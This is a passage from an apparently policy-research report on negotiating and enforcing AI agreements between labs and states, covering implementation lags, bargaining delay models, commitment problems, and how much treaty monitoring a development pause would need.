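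The right lag also depends on how people learn about the technology. Koh (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, separates learning by waiting from learning by doing, which means developing or using the technology on a larger scale. Waiting postpones the benefits, but learning by doing could irreversibly expand a dangerous technology. People lose little knowledge from an early restriction if they mostly learn by waiting. But if they mostly learn by doing, a complete halt could leave them nearly as ignorant as before, and limited use under supervision would teach them more.

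*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) examines a related choice for companies that buy AI. When they expect AI to improve quickly, it becomes more attractive overall, but committing fully today can become less attractive relative to waiting. A pilot project can be a good compromise if it teaches skills that will still be useful with later systems. Waiting is most appealing when parts of the installed system would be hard to replace.

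Lawmakers face a similar choice, but their delay exposes other people to harm, whereas a company that waits gives up only its own gains. They could pilot a rule by first requiring developers to report test results and setting limits on those results later. They could also put technical thresholds in an annex that is easier to amend than the rest of the law, so they don't have to wait until every number is right.

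### Date, phases, trigger or later decision

The parties do not have to choose a single application date. They can start some duties before others, tie the start to a trigger, or leave the decision for later.

A fixed start date is the easiest to plan for and the hardest to dispute, but the parties cannot know how capable AI will be by then. If the rule instead starts when AI reaches a set capability, they know the capability but not the date. Suppose, as this report's own illustration, that AI can do 8-hour tasks today, and the parties choose between starting the rule in 12 months and starting it when AI can do 64-hour tasks.

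| If time horizons double every | Tasks AI can do at the fixed date | Months until the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 128 hours | 9 |
| 4 months | 64 hours | 12 |
| 7 months | 26 hours | 21 |

The trigger adapts to the speed of progress, so the less the parties know about that speed, the more attractive the trigger is. But someone has to measure progress, and 64 hours is far above what METR can measure reliably with its current tasks.

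A developer that controls the measurements can also delay the rule. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* models firms that choose what information to gather and disclose to influence when a regulator acts. Even a promise of future information can make the regulator hold off, because it raises the benefit of waiting. A developer close to the threshold could promise a better study next quarter, and then promise another. Outside testers would make this harder, and so would a clause that starts the rule on a fixed date if the trigger has not been met by then.

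The design of the trigger also affects the veil. If each developer becomes bound when its own model passes the threshold, the leading developer can expect to be restricted first and may object. If all developers become bound as soon as any model passes, the leader has less reason to object, though a developer far behind could be restricted because of a danger it did not create.

A phased start lets the parties begin with duties that are cheap, easy to check or useful for learning. Reporting could start after a month, outside audits after a year and a cap on computing power after two. Companies would gain less from a last-minute rush if the limits tightened in steps. But the parties might apply the easy duties and then cancel the difficult ones.

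The order of the phases can also create problems. Fagan and Levmore warn against laws whose benefits arrive quickly and whose costs arrive later, and give government borrowing as an example. An AI law could have this flaw if it gave developers immediate protection from lawsuits but delayed their safety duties by two years. Developers could then keep the protection while lobbying against the duties. Fagan and Levmore are more open to laws that impose burdens first and bring benefits later, as some climate proposals do.

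Leaving the decision for later postpones adoption as well as application. Ginsburg and Dixon distinguish clauses that require a future legislature to decide an issue from clauses that merely allow it to. Among the issues they checked, the average number of these clauses per constitution rose from 1.6 before 1919 to 3.5 after the Second World War. Such clauses lower the stakes of the first agreement and make it easier to correct a decision later. But a legislature can have too many decisions to make, or never make the ones left to it.

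Leaving a decision for later has the same weakness as setting a renewal date, because the parties may know by then who is ahead. If Aster and Boreal only promise to negotiate a cap in a year, the company in front can demand a weak one. They could instead agree now on a target level of risk and have an independent body set the cap later. The body could use the latest evidence without giving either company a new chance to bargain, as long as neither controls its appointments or budget.

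## Why do negotiations drag on when delay costs everyone?

Negotiations can last longer than the implementation lag, which begins only when the parties agree. This is surprising because the best-known model of bargaining predicts immediate agreement.

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. One makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next offer. Both know everything about each other, and both are impatient. A share that arrives one round later is worth only δ times as much, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. (It has nothing to do with the δ in the formula for the best lag.)

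Suppose the player whose turn it is to propose can expect a share of x. If the other player refuses, it becomes the proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth δx today. An offer of δx is therefore just enough, and the proposer keeps the rest:

x = 1 − δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ)

If δ is 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53 percent and the other player 47 percent. They agree in the first round because both can work out what would happen if the other player refused the offer.

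Patience affects the terms of a deal but not how quickly the parties reach it. If Aster proposes first and has a discount factor of 0.9 to Boreal's 0.8, Aster gets 71 percent. If they swap discount factors, Aster gets 36 percent (own calculation from Rubinstein's formula). A company that is running out of money should therefore accept a bad deal quickly rather than hold up the talks.

Real people are less predictable. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* found that learning and fairness, as well as rational calculation, affected the outcome. The researchers had to allow for a bias toward refusing unequal offers to explain how far opening offers strayed from earlier agreements.

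Small changes to the rules of the game can also produce delay. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995), the players choose how to act while they disagree, which makes delay possible even with perfect information. Aster and Boreal are in a similar position, since both can keep training models during the talks. In *Reinterpreting the meaning of breakdown* (Vidal-Puga, 2005), talks can end suddenly with the last offer becoming final, and a proposer can sometimes do better after a delay than by agreeing immediately.

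### Refusing an offer to show strength

Delay is easier to explain if each party knows something that the other doesn't. Suppose Aster could do well without an agreement because it has a strong unreleased model. It can tell Boreal this, but a weaker company would make the same claim. Aster can support its claim by refusing an offer and waiting, which hurts Aster but would hurt a weaker company more.

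The political scientist James Fearon puts numbers on this. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, imagines two states that both want an agreement but prefer different versions of it. Each gets 1 a year from its preferred version and 0 from the other. Without an agreement, each loses an amount c every year, which is somewhere between 1 and 2 and which only that state knows. At a discount rate of r, a state holds out for

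t(c) = (1/r) × ln[c / (2(c − 1))]

With r at 10 percent a year, a state that loses 2 a year gives in immediately. One that loses 1.5 holds out for about four years, and one that loses 1.1 holds out for 17. The state that loses less without an agreement therefore gets its preferred version, but both states bear losses while they wait to find out which one that is.

The talks end when the first state gives up, which takes (1 − ln 2)/r on average, or about three years at this discount rate (own calculation). Fearon puts the expected delay at (ln 8 − 1)/r, or almost 11 years, but that is the average time at which the more stubborn state would give up. Both formulas support his conclusion that delay grows when states care more about the future.

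Delay also depends on who makes the offers. *Only Time Will Tell* (2020) summarises research on sales in which only the seller has private information. If the buyer makes all the offers and both sides know that a sale would benefit them, they can agree at once. If they take turns making offers, some sellers may hold out for a while to get a higher price.

Negotiators may also refuse offers because they can't adapt to each stage of the talks. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt, 2025) models bargainers who cannot track exactly how far a negotiation has progressed. They can credibly refuse a last-minute ultimatum because they do not treat the last minute differently. The other side then makes concessions early to avoid a breakdown, but some offers still fail. A ministry whose diplomats must follow fixed instructions might behave similarly.

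### Waiting for the other side to give in

Suppose two companies, Aster and Boreal, agree that they need a cap on computing power, but each wants a version that suits its own chips (own illustration). Each company values its preferred version at 10 units more than the other version, and loses 1 unit for every month without a cap. The talks end when one of them gives in. Economists call this a war of attrition.

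It is worth holding out for another month only if the chance that the rival gives in, multiplied by 10, is at least 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, each company gives in at the rate that makes the other indifferent between waiting and conceding:

Monthly concession rate = monthly cost / gain from winning = 1/10

The two companies' combined rate of giving in is 20 percent a month, so the standoff lasts five months on average, with a 9 percent chance of lasting more than a year. By the end, each company has lost an average of 5 by waiting, or 10 between them. These combined losses equal the entire gain from winning, so on average neither company does better than if it had given in on the first day.

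The game also has equilibria with less delay. In one, both companies expect Boreal to give in, so it does so immediately. The formula therefore shows how bad the standoff can get, but a shared expectation about who will concede can prevent it.

Waiting for an AI agreement may also increase the danger to both sides. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) includes this possibility in a model of a war of attrition. If each month without a cap brought a 1 percent chance of an accident costing each company 100, each company's expected monthly cost would double from 1 to 2 (own illustration). The expected standoff would shrink to two and a half months, but the companies would still lose a combined average of 10.

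Alesina and Drazen (1989; journal version 1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, used this kind of model to explain why governments let debt and inflation grow for years even when everyone can see that they will have to stop. In the model, two groups agree that taxes must rise, but the group that gives in pays more than half of the increase. Each group knows how badly it suffers from the delay, but not how badly the other does. As time passes without a concession, each learns that its rival isn't suffering badly enough to have given in already. A group gives in when the harm from waiting another moment equals the chance that its rival will concede in that moment multiplied by what the group would gain from that concession.

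If the groups share the taxes equally, they agree immediately. The more unequal the split, the longer they can expect to wait. Anything that makes the crisis easier to bear, such as automatic adjustments for inflation, also delays its end. Voluntary safety measures could similarly prolong AI talks by making it easier to go without a treaty.

Alesina and Drazen note that governments often succeed with plans similar to ones that had failed. France stabilized its finances in 1926 with a programme much like that of 1924, and Germany's successful reform of November 1923 followed several similar attempts. A war of attrition would produce this pattern, since one side eventually accepts terms it had refused. But Alesina and Drazen used these cases to motivate their model, so the cases are not an independent test of it.

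In a later study of many more countries, *Who Adjusts and When?*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) found that governments were more likely to stabilize during crises, just after taking office, and when they had large majorities or faced few constraints. The effect of crises fits the theory well. Strong governments may be more likely to stabilize simply because they can impose the burden without waiting for anyone to concede.

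### Long agreements are worth fighting over

An agreement that will last for decades is easier to enforce because a party that cheats has more future cooperation to lose. Fearon accepts this but points out that the parties must first choose which agreement to enforce. The longer the agreement will last, the more each party gains from getting its preferred terms, and the longer it may hold out for them.

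In his version of the war of attrition with known costs, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x − y is how much more a state gains each year from its preferred deal than from the other one, and c₁ and c₂ are what the two states lose each year without a deal. In Fearon's example, x − y is 1, c₁ and c₂ are both 5, and the discount rate is 10 percent a year. The expected delay is one year, and the states agree within a year 63 percent of the time. If they discounted the future at 5 percent, the expected delay would double to two years (own calculation).

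The effect is just as large for Aster and Boreal. Suppose the preferred version of the cap is worth an extra 0.5 for each month the cap lasts after they sign (own illustration).

| How long the cap lasts | Gain from winning | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 5 | 2.5 months |
| 20 months | 10 | 5 months |
| 40 months | 20 | 10 months |
| 100 months | 50 | 25 months |

Doubling the stakes doubles the delay. A permanent cap could therefore take far longer to negotiate than a temporary one with the same content.

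A series of short agreements would not necessarily reduce the total time spent negotiating. Ten 10-month caps would need ten rounds of talks averaging 2.5 months each, or 25 months in total, the same as a single 100-month cap. But the first protection would arrive much sooner, and the companies could correct mistakes at each renewal. They could also avoid gaps between caps by keeping the old one in force until they agreed on a new one, although a company that preferred the old terms would then have little reason to hurry.

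An implementation lag can also shorten the talks by making the parties less sure which terms will favour them. Suppose one version of a rule gives the leader 10 more than the alternative and the follower 10 less (own illustration). If Aster has a 90 percent chance of leading, it expects to gain 8 from that version and Boreal expects to lose 8. If each month of talks costs each party 1, they can expect the talks to last four months. With κ at 0.05, as in the earlier model, a 12-month lag cuts the expected gain and loss to 4.4 each and the expected length of the talks to 2.2 months.

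That lag adds a year before the rule starts but shortens the talks by less than two months. If the stakes were ten times larger, the same lag would shorten the talks from 40 months to 22, and the rule would start after about 34 months instead of 40. In this model, a lag can bring the start forward only if talks over an immediate rule would last longer than 1/κ, which is 20 months here.

Fearon's argument also applies to talks that never become serious. If states doubt that they could enforce any agreement, they have no reason to bargain hard over its terms, so they may sign something vague or not negotiate at all. This makes the historical record hard to interpret. Fearon cites Putnam and Bayne's study of the 1978 Bonn economic summit, which found little evidence that fear of cheating hampered the negotiations, but governments that were very afraid of cheating might not have started negotiating.

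The model's weakest part is that it allows only two versions of the deal. Real negotiators can usually agree on something in between, and Fearon accepts that this might reduce the delay. Compromise would not always eliminate the delay, because a party with private information may still hold out to show that it needs a better offer.

### Waiting to find out where one stands

Negotiators can also delay when they all have the same information. *When the powerful drag their feet* (Schure, Passarelli and Scoones, 2007) models a group that will vote on a limit for all its members. The members don't yet know how much the limit will burden each of them. They first vote on whether to set it now or after they find out.

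If members set the limit now, they don't yet know which limit will suit them, so they all want the same one. If they wait until they know, each votes for the limit that suits it, and members with more voting power are better able to protect themselves. More powerful members therefore tend to prefer a late decision, while weaker members tend to prefer an early one.

A member's size, meaning how much its behaviour affects everyone else, has the opposite effect. If a large member loses a late vote, the winners have a lot to gain from restricting it tightly. A leading AI developer may be both large and powerful, so the model does not clearly predict which timing it would choose.

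When every member has a veto, waiting is worse for everyone. The member that a limit would hurt most can block any limit that would constrain it, so a late vote produces no binding limit. Even powerful members can therefore prefer to decide early.

Schure and colleagues cite research on American oil fields as evidence. Companies that drill separately into a shared field recover less oil than they would by operating it as one unit. Wyoming encouraged companies to agree on joint operation early in exploration, and fields with such agreements produced 50 to 85 percent of the state's oil each year from 1948 to 1975. Where companies negotiated after developing the fields, the share was 9 to 38 percent in Oklahoma and at most 20 percent in Texas. Early talks seem to have helped, but Texas also required unanimous consent, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

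Someone who can control later decisions has less reason to accept rules now. In a study of 748 decisions by Canadian firms on whether to adopt voluntary governance guidelines, firms were less likely to adopt them if they had a majority shareholder or if a member of the executive board held more than 10 percent of the shares.

The model assumes that members cannot pay each other to agree early and that nobody can reopen a limit once it is set. Schure and colleagues expect that if limits could be reopened, powerful members would accept more early agreements and challenge them later.

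### When does a reluctant party let a proposal pass?

Many international bodies decide by consensus, meaning a proposal passes if nobody blocks it. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models members who can support a proposal, veto it or stand aside. In the model, a member that would gain from a veto today still stands aside if it would lose at least as much in future cooperation.

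Suppose a country would gain 3 points now by using its veto but lose 5 later (own illustration). If it values the later loss at 80 percent of its full size, the loss counts as 4, which exceeds the gain, so it does not veto. If it values the loss at only 50 percent, the loss counts as 2.5, so it vetoes.

The least willing member determines how demanding a proposal can be. If nine countries would accept a strict cap and the tenth would accept only a weak one, the group can pass only the weak cap. Persuading more of the nine to speak in favour of the strict cap makes no difference.

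The drafters can win over the tenth country by asking for less, but this may weaken their threats. Suppose a group warns that it will stop all meaningful cooperation after a veto. If a country does veto, the group's members may prefer to pass another modest proposal, so a country that expects this has less to fear from using its veto.

van Elteren and Kleshnina also trained pairs of simple learning programs to play this kind of game for two million rounds. In one setting, the pairs agreed in 95 percent of the final rounds, but only 0.3 percent of them had strategies that neither program could improve on in any situation. With different starting values, agreement fell to 77 percent, while 38 to 39 percent of pairs passed this test. Frequent agreement was therefore a poor guide to whether the players would stick to their strategies after a dispute.

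One study examined proposals in 366 papers submitted since 1991 to the yearly meetings of the Antarctic Treaty, where any voting country present can block a decision. Governments immediately adopted 80 percent of the proposals to revise existing arrangements, but only 38 percent of the proposals for new ones. The gap fell from 42 to 28 percentage points after adjusting for the period, the agenda and whether the proposal concerned a specific site.

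Many of the new proposals were only delayed. Among those with a clear later outcome, governments adopted 83 percent within two meetings, compared with 97 percent of revisions. Revisions may pass sooner because they require less, but many also follow scheduled reviews. Van Elteren and Kleshnina noticed these patterns while reading the records, so the figures illustrate their model but don't test it.

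The same country can block one proposal and help pass a related one. China has opposed special protection for emperor penguins as a species, and that proposal remains stalled. But in 2025 it co-proposed a revised plan to protect a single colony at Amanda Bay, and the plan passed. AI negotiators might likewise get further by first adopting a modest reporting duty and then revising it. The risk is that if a revision fails, the old rule stays in force, even if AI has changed so much that the rule no longer protects anyone.

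### How to tell the explanations apart

Several of these causes could delay the same talks, but each should leave different evidence. The predictions below are this report's own, based on the models.

| Cause of delay | Evidence in talks between states | Evidence in talks between labs |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Talks speed up after inspectors count each side's chips | Talks speed up after outsiders test unreleased models |
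| War of attrition | A government accepts terms it rejected earlier, though it has learned nothing new about the danger | A lab short of money accepts terms it had refused |
| Long duration | A two-year cap takes less time to negotiate than a permanent one with the same content | Labs settle pledges with an end date faster than open-ended ones |
| Waiting to learn one's position | The most powerful government asks to postpone, while weaker ones want to sign | The lab with most influence over the terms wants to wait until the next models are out |
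| One reluctant party | The text passes soon after drafters satisfy a single objector | A joint pledge is only as strict as the least willing lab allows |

If an accident ended a deadlock, it would be hard to tell why. The accident makes further delay more harmful, as in a war of attrition, but both sides may also learn from it how dangerous AI is. Researchers could compare the final text with earlier drafts and check whether the parties' own assessments of the danger had changed. A final text similar to an earlier draft, along with unchanged assessments, would suggest attrition.

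Some delays may have little to do with bargaining tactics. Fearon lists other possible causes: the complexity of the subject, disagreements among scientists and the time leaders need to build support at home. If these were the main causes, talks would move slowly even on clauses where the parties' interests coincide. Fear of cheating would be the more likely obstacle if negotiators spent most of their time on inspections and hardly any on how high to set a cap.

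Testing these explanations requires dated drafts and a record of who objected to what. Labs rarely have to publish either, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a joint pledge followed months of bargaining or none.

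## Will a party that pulls ahead keep the agreement?

After signing, the parties learn things they did not know during the talks. Suppose the United States and China agree to share Forethought's 10,000 units of resources equally when each has an even chance of winning a race, and later news raises the American chance to 95 percent (own illustration). On the logarithmic scale, racing is now worth 6,310 units to the United States, while the agreement gives it 5,000, so it will leave if it can do so without a penalty. A country that didn't mind risk would want to leave as soon as its chance rose above 50 percent.

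A deal signed under uncertainty is most fragile when the uncertainty ends, because one side then knows that it no longer needs the protection it signed up for. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want now fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. An insurer would also rather not pay after a house burns down, but a court can make it pay, whereas no court can force a great power to hand over half of what it could take for itself.

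A long implementation lag does not stop the party that pulls ahead from leaving the agreement. In the earlier model, Aster would sign a rule that makes the leader 10 worse off and the follower 14 better off if it took effect about 31 months later. When the rule takes effect, though, one of the two companies will be ahead, and complying will make it 10 worse off. It will leave unless leaving would make it worse off by more than that. If both companies foresee this, the promised gain of 14 has no value to them when they sign.

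### Promises that a rising power cannot keep

War destroys part of what states are fighting over, so some peaceful division would leave both sides better off. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks why they fight anyway. Private information can explain why they fail to agree on such a division, just as it can explain slow negotiations. But Powell shows that war can also break out between states that know everything about each other.

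Aster and Boreal can illustrate his model, with numbers chosen for this report. The two companies share a market that yields 1 a year for ever, which is worth 10 today at a discount factor of 0.9. Either company can start an all-out race in which the winner takes the whole market, but the race destroys a fifth of the market's value. Aster would win a race today with a probability of 70 percent, so racing is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 to Aster and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 to Boreal. Both could gain by dividing the market instead, because they could share the 2 that a race would destroy.

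Now suppose both know that Boreal's chance of winning will rise from 30 to 70 percent next year and stay there. To stop Aster from racing today, Boreal has to offer it at least 5.6. Even if Aster keeps all of this year's market, which is worth 1, Boreal must promise it about 5.1 of the 10 next year's market will be worth. That would leave Boreal with 4.9, when it could get 5.6 by racing. Aster races now because it knows Boreal would break its promise.

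If Boreal's chance were going to rise only to 50 percent, racing next year would give it just 4, and it could keep its promise. The deal fails once its chance will exceed about 61 percent. Powell's general condition for failure is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

B is the value of everything there is to divide, now and later, and δ is the discount factor. M₁ is what the rising side could secure by fighting, and M₂ is what the declining side could. Bargaining breaks down when the rising side's power grows in one period (the left side of the inequality) by more than the bargaining surplus (the right side).

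In the example, the company that is still ahead starts the race. A party may therefore break an agreement after pulling ahead or just before it expects to fall behind.

Better information does not solve this kind of problem and can bring the conflict closer. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, which became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it grew more certain of what he wanted. Aster could likewise decide to race if tests showed that Boreal would soon overtake it.

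Powell finds that the same condition explains why states attack when they fear their rival will strike first. A company that keeps negotiating gives its rival a chance to move first. If moving first instead of second raised a company's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, neither company could safely wait (own calculation, assuming very patient companies and a race that wastes a fifth of the market).

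Concessions can also shift power, as when a state gives up a mountain pass. Many small concessions need not lead to war, but a single large one can. Aster might therefore be able to sell chips to Boreal in small batches, but handing over its best model all at once would be too dangerous.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising side does not prevent the problem by limiting its own future power. States have done this by creating demilitarized zones and abandoning weapons programmes. Boreal could agree to buy fewer chips, so that its chance of winning never rose above 61 percent. But it would have to do so before it became strong, in a way that Aster could check and Boreal could not quickly undo.

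### The four payoffs in Gan's model

In Powell's model, everyone can see power shifting. Gan studies a pause during which neither country's best system improves. The gap between them stays the same, but the time to respond to a breach still shrinks.

Gan builds each country's payoffs from a few assumed values. Survival is worth 1, and full strategic control is worth another 4. If no country gains full control, the countries split the 4 equally. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, while pausing subtracts 0.2. The risk of catastrophe rises with the number of countries that develop AI.

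| What the country and its rival do | Risk of catastrophe | Value if no catastrophe | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| The country advances, its rival waits | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The country waits, its rival advances | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The leader first proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. A country that discovers in time that the other is secretly advancing gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it waits, so its threat to restart is credible.

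### How much monitoring is enough?

Suppose inspectors would discover a breach at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has a response window of w months. The chance that they miss the breach for the whole window is e^(−mw). A country complies if cheating pays no more than 2.5 on average:

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This requires e^(−mw) to be at most 1.5/2.2, so mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.032 per month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breach, but they would have a 32 percent chance of discovering it within the window, which is just enough to deter it.

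Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m. A country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will pay for a rate of at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. At that rate, mw reaches 0.383 only if w is at least

0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

This is the critical response window. With less time to respond, the countries need more monitoring than they are willing to buy.

Monitoring that can deter a country from cheating might not stop one that cheats anyway. At the minimum monitoring rate, a country that cheated would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even at the highest rate the countries would pay for, it would succeed 51 percent of the time at the start of the pause (own calculation). The agreement relies on both governments weighing the odds as they do in the model, and a reckless or desperate leader might cheat regardless.

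### Why the window shrinks

In the model, a follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for picking up the leader's methods. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start of the pause. Each month it closes about a tenth of the remaining gap, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer, and the follower has to close the last of the gap mostly through its own research. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

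The follower's own research depends on its computing power, which keeps growing while both countries comply. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed doubles every year as a result. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 is as far behind as it was in month 0, but it can do its own research four times as fast. It needs only 5.74 months to catch up.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
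|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so cooperation is still barely worthwhile in month 18 but not in month 24. In month 24 the countries could still deter a breach, but neither would find it worthwhile. The window reaches the critical 6.89 months in month 18.9, well before the end of the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project proposes in Plan A.

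Powell describes a similar worry about the cost of deterrence. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but that paying for this indefinitely might drive the country to war or some form of dictatorship. Keeping the peace can become so expensive that a party prefers war, even though nobody has cheated.

The date depends heavily on a few assumptions:

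| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Response delay of one month | 14.8 |
| Response delay of two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Each month of response delay uses up a month of the window, so the agreement ends about four months sooner. Faster inspections would help little if a government then needed weeks to approve a restart and get its data centres running again.

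Gan's pause ends after 36 months. A follower that started cheating in month 31.8 or later could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so the model does not apply to those last few months. Month 31.8 is therefore not when cooperation breaks down if monitoring costs half as much.

### Near-equal rivals have less time

In Forethought's model, evenly matched countries have the most to gain from sharing resources, but in Gan's they have the hardest time enforcing a pause. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, because it does not depend on diffusion, which fades. Deterring the follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, more than either country would pay for. Halving the price of monitoring would cut the critical window to about 3.4 months and allow the agreement to start.

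If the countries are also equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts one ahead. Whether the agreement can hold then depends on how big a lead that country needs to win. If six months is enough, no agreement can start. If it needs a lead equal to 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement can hold until month 12.4.

A pause preserves the division of strategic control that the countries expect from an open race, so a country expecting a smaller share gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. If the leader expects 60 percent of control instead of 50 percent, the follower has less reason to keep the agreement, and it lasts only until month 2.9. If the leader expects 45 percent, the agreement lasts until month 25.7.

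A treaty that favours the current leader might be easier for the leader to sign, but it might also be harder to maintain because the follower has less to lose by cheating.

The countries can extend the agreement by promising to do the same amount of safety research and letting inspectors check it. This reduces the danger only while both comply, so it makes cooperation more valuable without making a breach more attractive. Gan's simulation suggests it would cut the risk of catastrophe in a three-year pause by about a third. With a similar cut in the example, the value of cooperation rises from 2.5 to 2.6, the critical window falls to 5.44 months, and the agreement can hold until month 25.5. The improvement disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

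### How much do these dates tell us?

Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring to illustrate the method, so these dates are not forecasts. The model comes from a single November 2026 preprint and leaves out false alarms and renegotiation, either of which could change the result.

The payoffs also assume much less danger than the scenario used in the rest of the paper, in which a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that discovered a breach would rather let its rival win than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring could deter a breach. After 6.1 months, safety research would lower the risk enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement could then hold only until month 10.4.

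The agreement can also fail when a race is less dangerous. In a version where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the leader would restart, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately. A pause may therefore be easiest to sustain when a race looks dangerous enough to avoid, but not so dangerous that nobody would respond to a breach.

The model's most questionable assumption is that a follower wins something decisive as soon as it catches up with the frozen leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months. But the leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If what matters is reaching that level first, the breach fails even though nobody responded to it. It would succeed only if the follower could use its temporary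 lead for something, such as a cyberattack that cripples the leader's data centres.

The finding that countries have less time to respond as the months pass is better supported than any particular date. Gan varied the countries' computing power, capabilities and stakes, and in every case where they had any time to respond at the start, they had less by month 24. This follows from the assumption that research gets faster as computing power grows. A treaty that also limited new chips and data centres would make the time to respond shrink more slowly, but governments might find it harder to accept.

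### Does breaking a pause pay at all?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous that a state would not want to race if it trusted its rival to hold back. Other states might attack to stop the project, the winner might lose control of its own system, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

They call the situation a trust dilemma and give example payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their explanation.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 percent likely to do the same (own calculation). Inspectors would mainly have to reassure honest states, which is easier than catching determined cheats.

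The disagreement with Gan is about how dangerous governments think a lone advance would be. In Gan's example, it carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If governments put that risk above 34 percent, an unanswered breach would yield less than the 2.5 from cooperating, and neither country would want to breach the agreement while the other complied (own calculation).

A country's opinion of that risk can change during the pause. If its safety research went well, it might come to believe it could advance alone without much danger, and again be tempted to breach the agreement. Safety research makes cooperation more valuable in Gan's model, but results that one country kept to itself could make cooperation less valuable.

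Katzke and Futerman concede that fear of a rival can outweigh fear of the technology. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government that considers both outcomes equally bad will race. Their argument for cooperation depends on a treaty that makes China less likely to build superintelligence if the United States holds back.

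### When inspections reveal too much

To lower that number, each country has to let the other see what it is doing, which can itself be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman draw on *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), in which Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms treaties. Inspectors must see enough to tell whether a state complies, but if they see too much, they learn things that would help their own side in a war. A state may prefer an expensive arms race to revealing that much.

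Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so the model leaves out the danger that inspections will expose secrets. If exposed secrets hurt each country about three quarters as much as using those resources did, the total burden would be too high for the agreement to start (own calculation).

Leaks can also shorten the response window. Gan estimates that if the follower picked up the leader's methods at half the assumed rate, it would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. Inspectors who carried those methods home would help the follower catch up faster.

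Katzke and Futerman cite Vaynman and Volpe's finding that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when the technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI in general fits both descriptions. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence could be an exception because developing it would require the very largest data centres, which outsiders can see, and states could keep those sites separate from the computers that run their military systems.

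That is plausible for counting data centres but less so for judging what happens inside them. Companies train their most capable general-purpose systems to sell them, so an inspector may struggle to tell a commercial training run from a forbidden one without studying it closely. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

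### What could hold a leader to its promise?

Forethought considers several ways great powers could enforce a deal without a higher authority. The most familiar is balanced growth, in which both countries expand at the same rate and each retaliates against small breaches by the other. This works if each can observe the other's strength, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. In Powell's terms, balanced growth keeps every shift in power smaller than the surplus.

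In a repeated version of Gan's payoffs (own illustration), the incentive to cheat depends heavily on how likely a breach is to be decisive. Suppose two countries each receive 2.5 a year while they cooperate. A country that cheats gets 3.2 in the first year. After that, it either wins for good and continues to get 3.2 a year, or faces a race that yields 1.0 a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, cheating has a higher expected payoff than cooperating only if the chance of winning for good is above about 65 percent. At a discount factor of 0.5, the threshold is about 36 percent.

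Countries can reduce that chance by staying vulnerable to each other. Forethought points to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear weapons so that neither superpower could attack without fear of retaliation. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues developed a version of this idea for AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Forethought still worries that balanced growth is fragile, because a country might secretly build up the technology it needs to break away.

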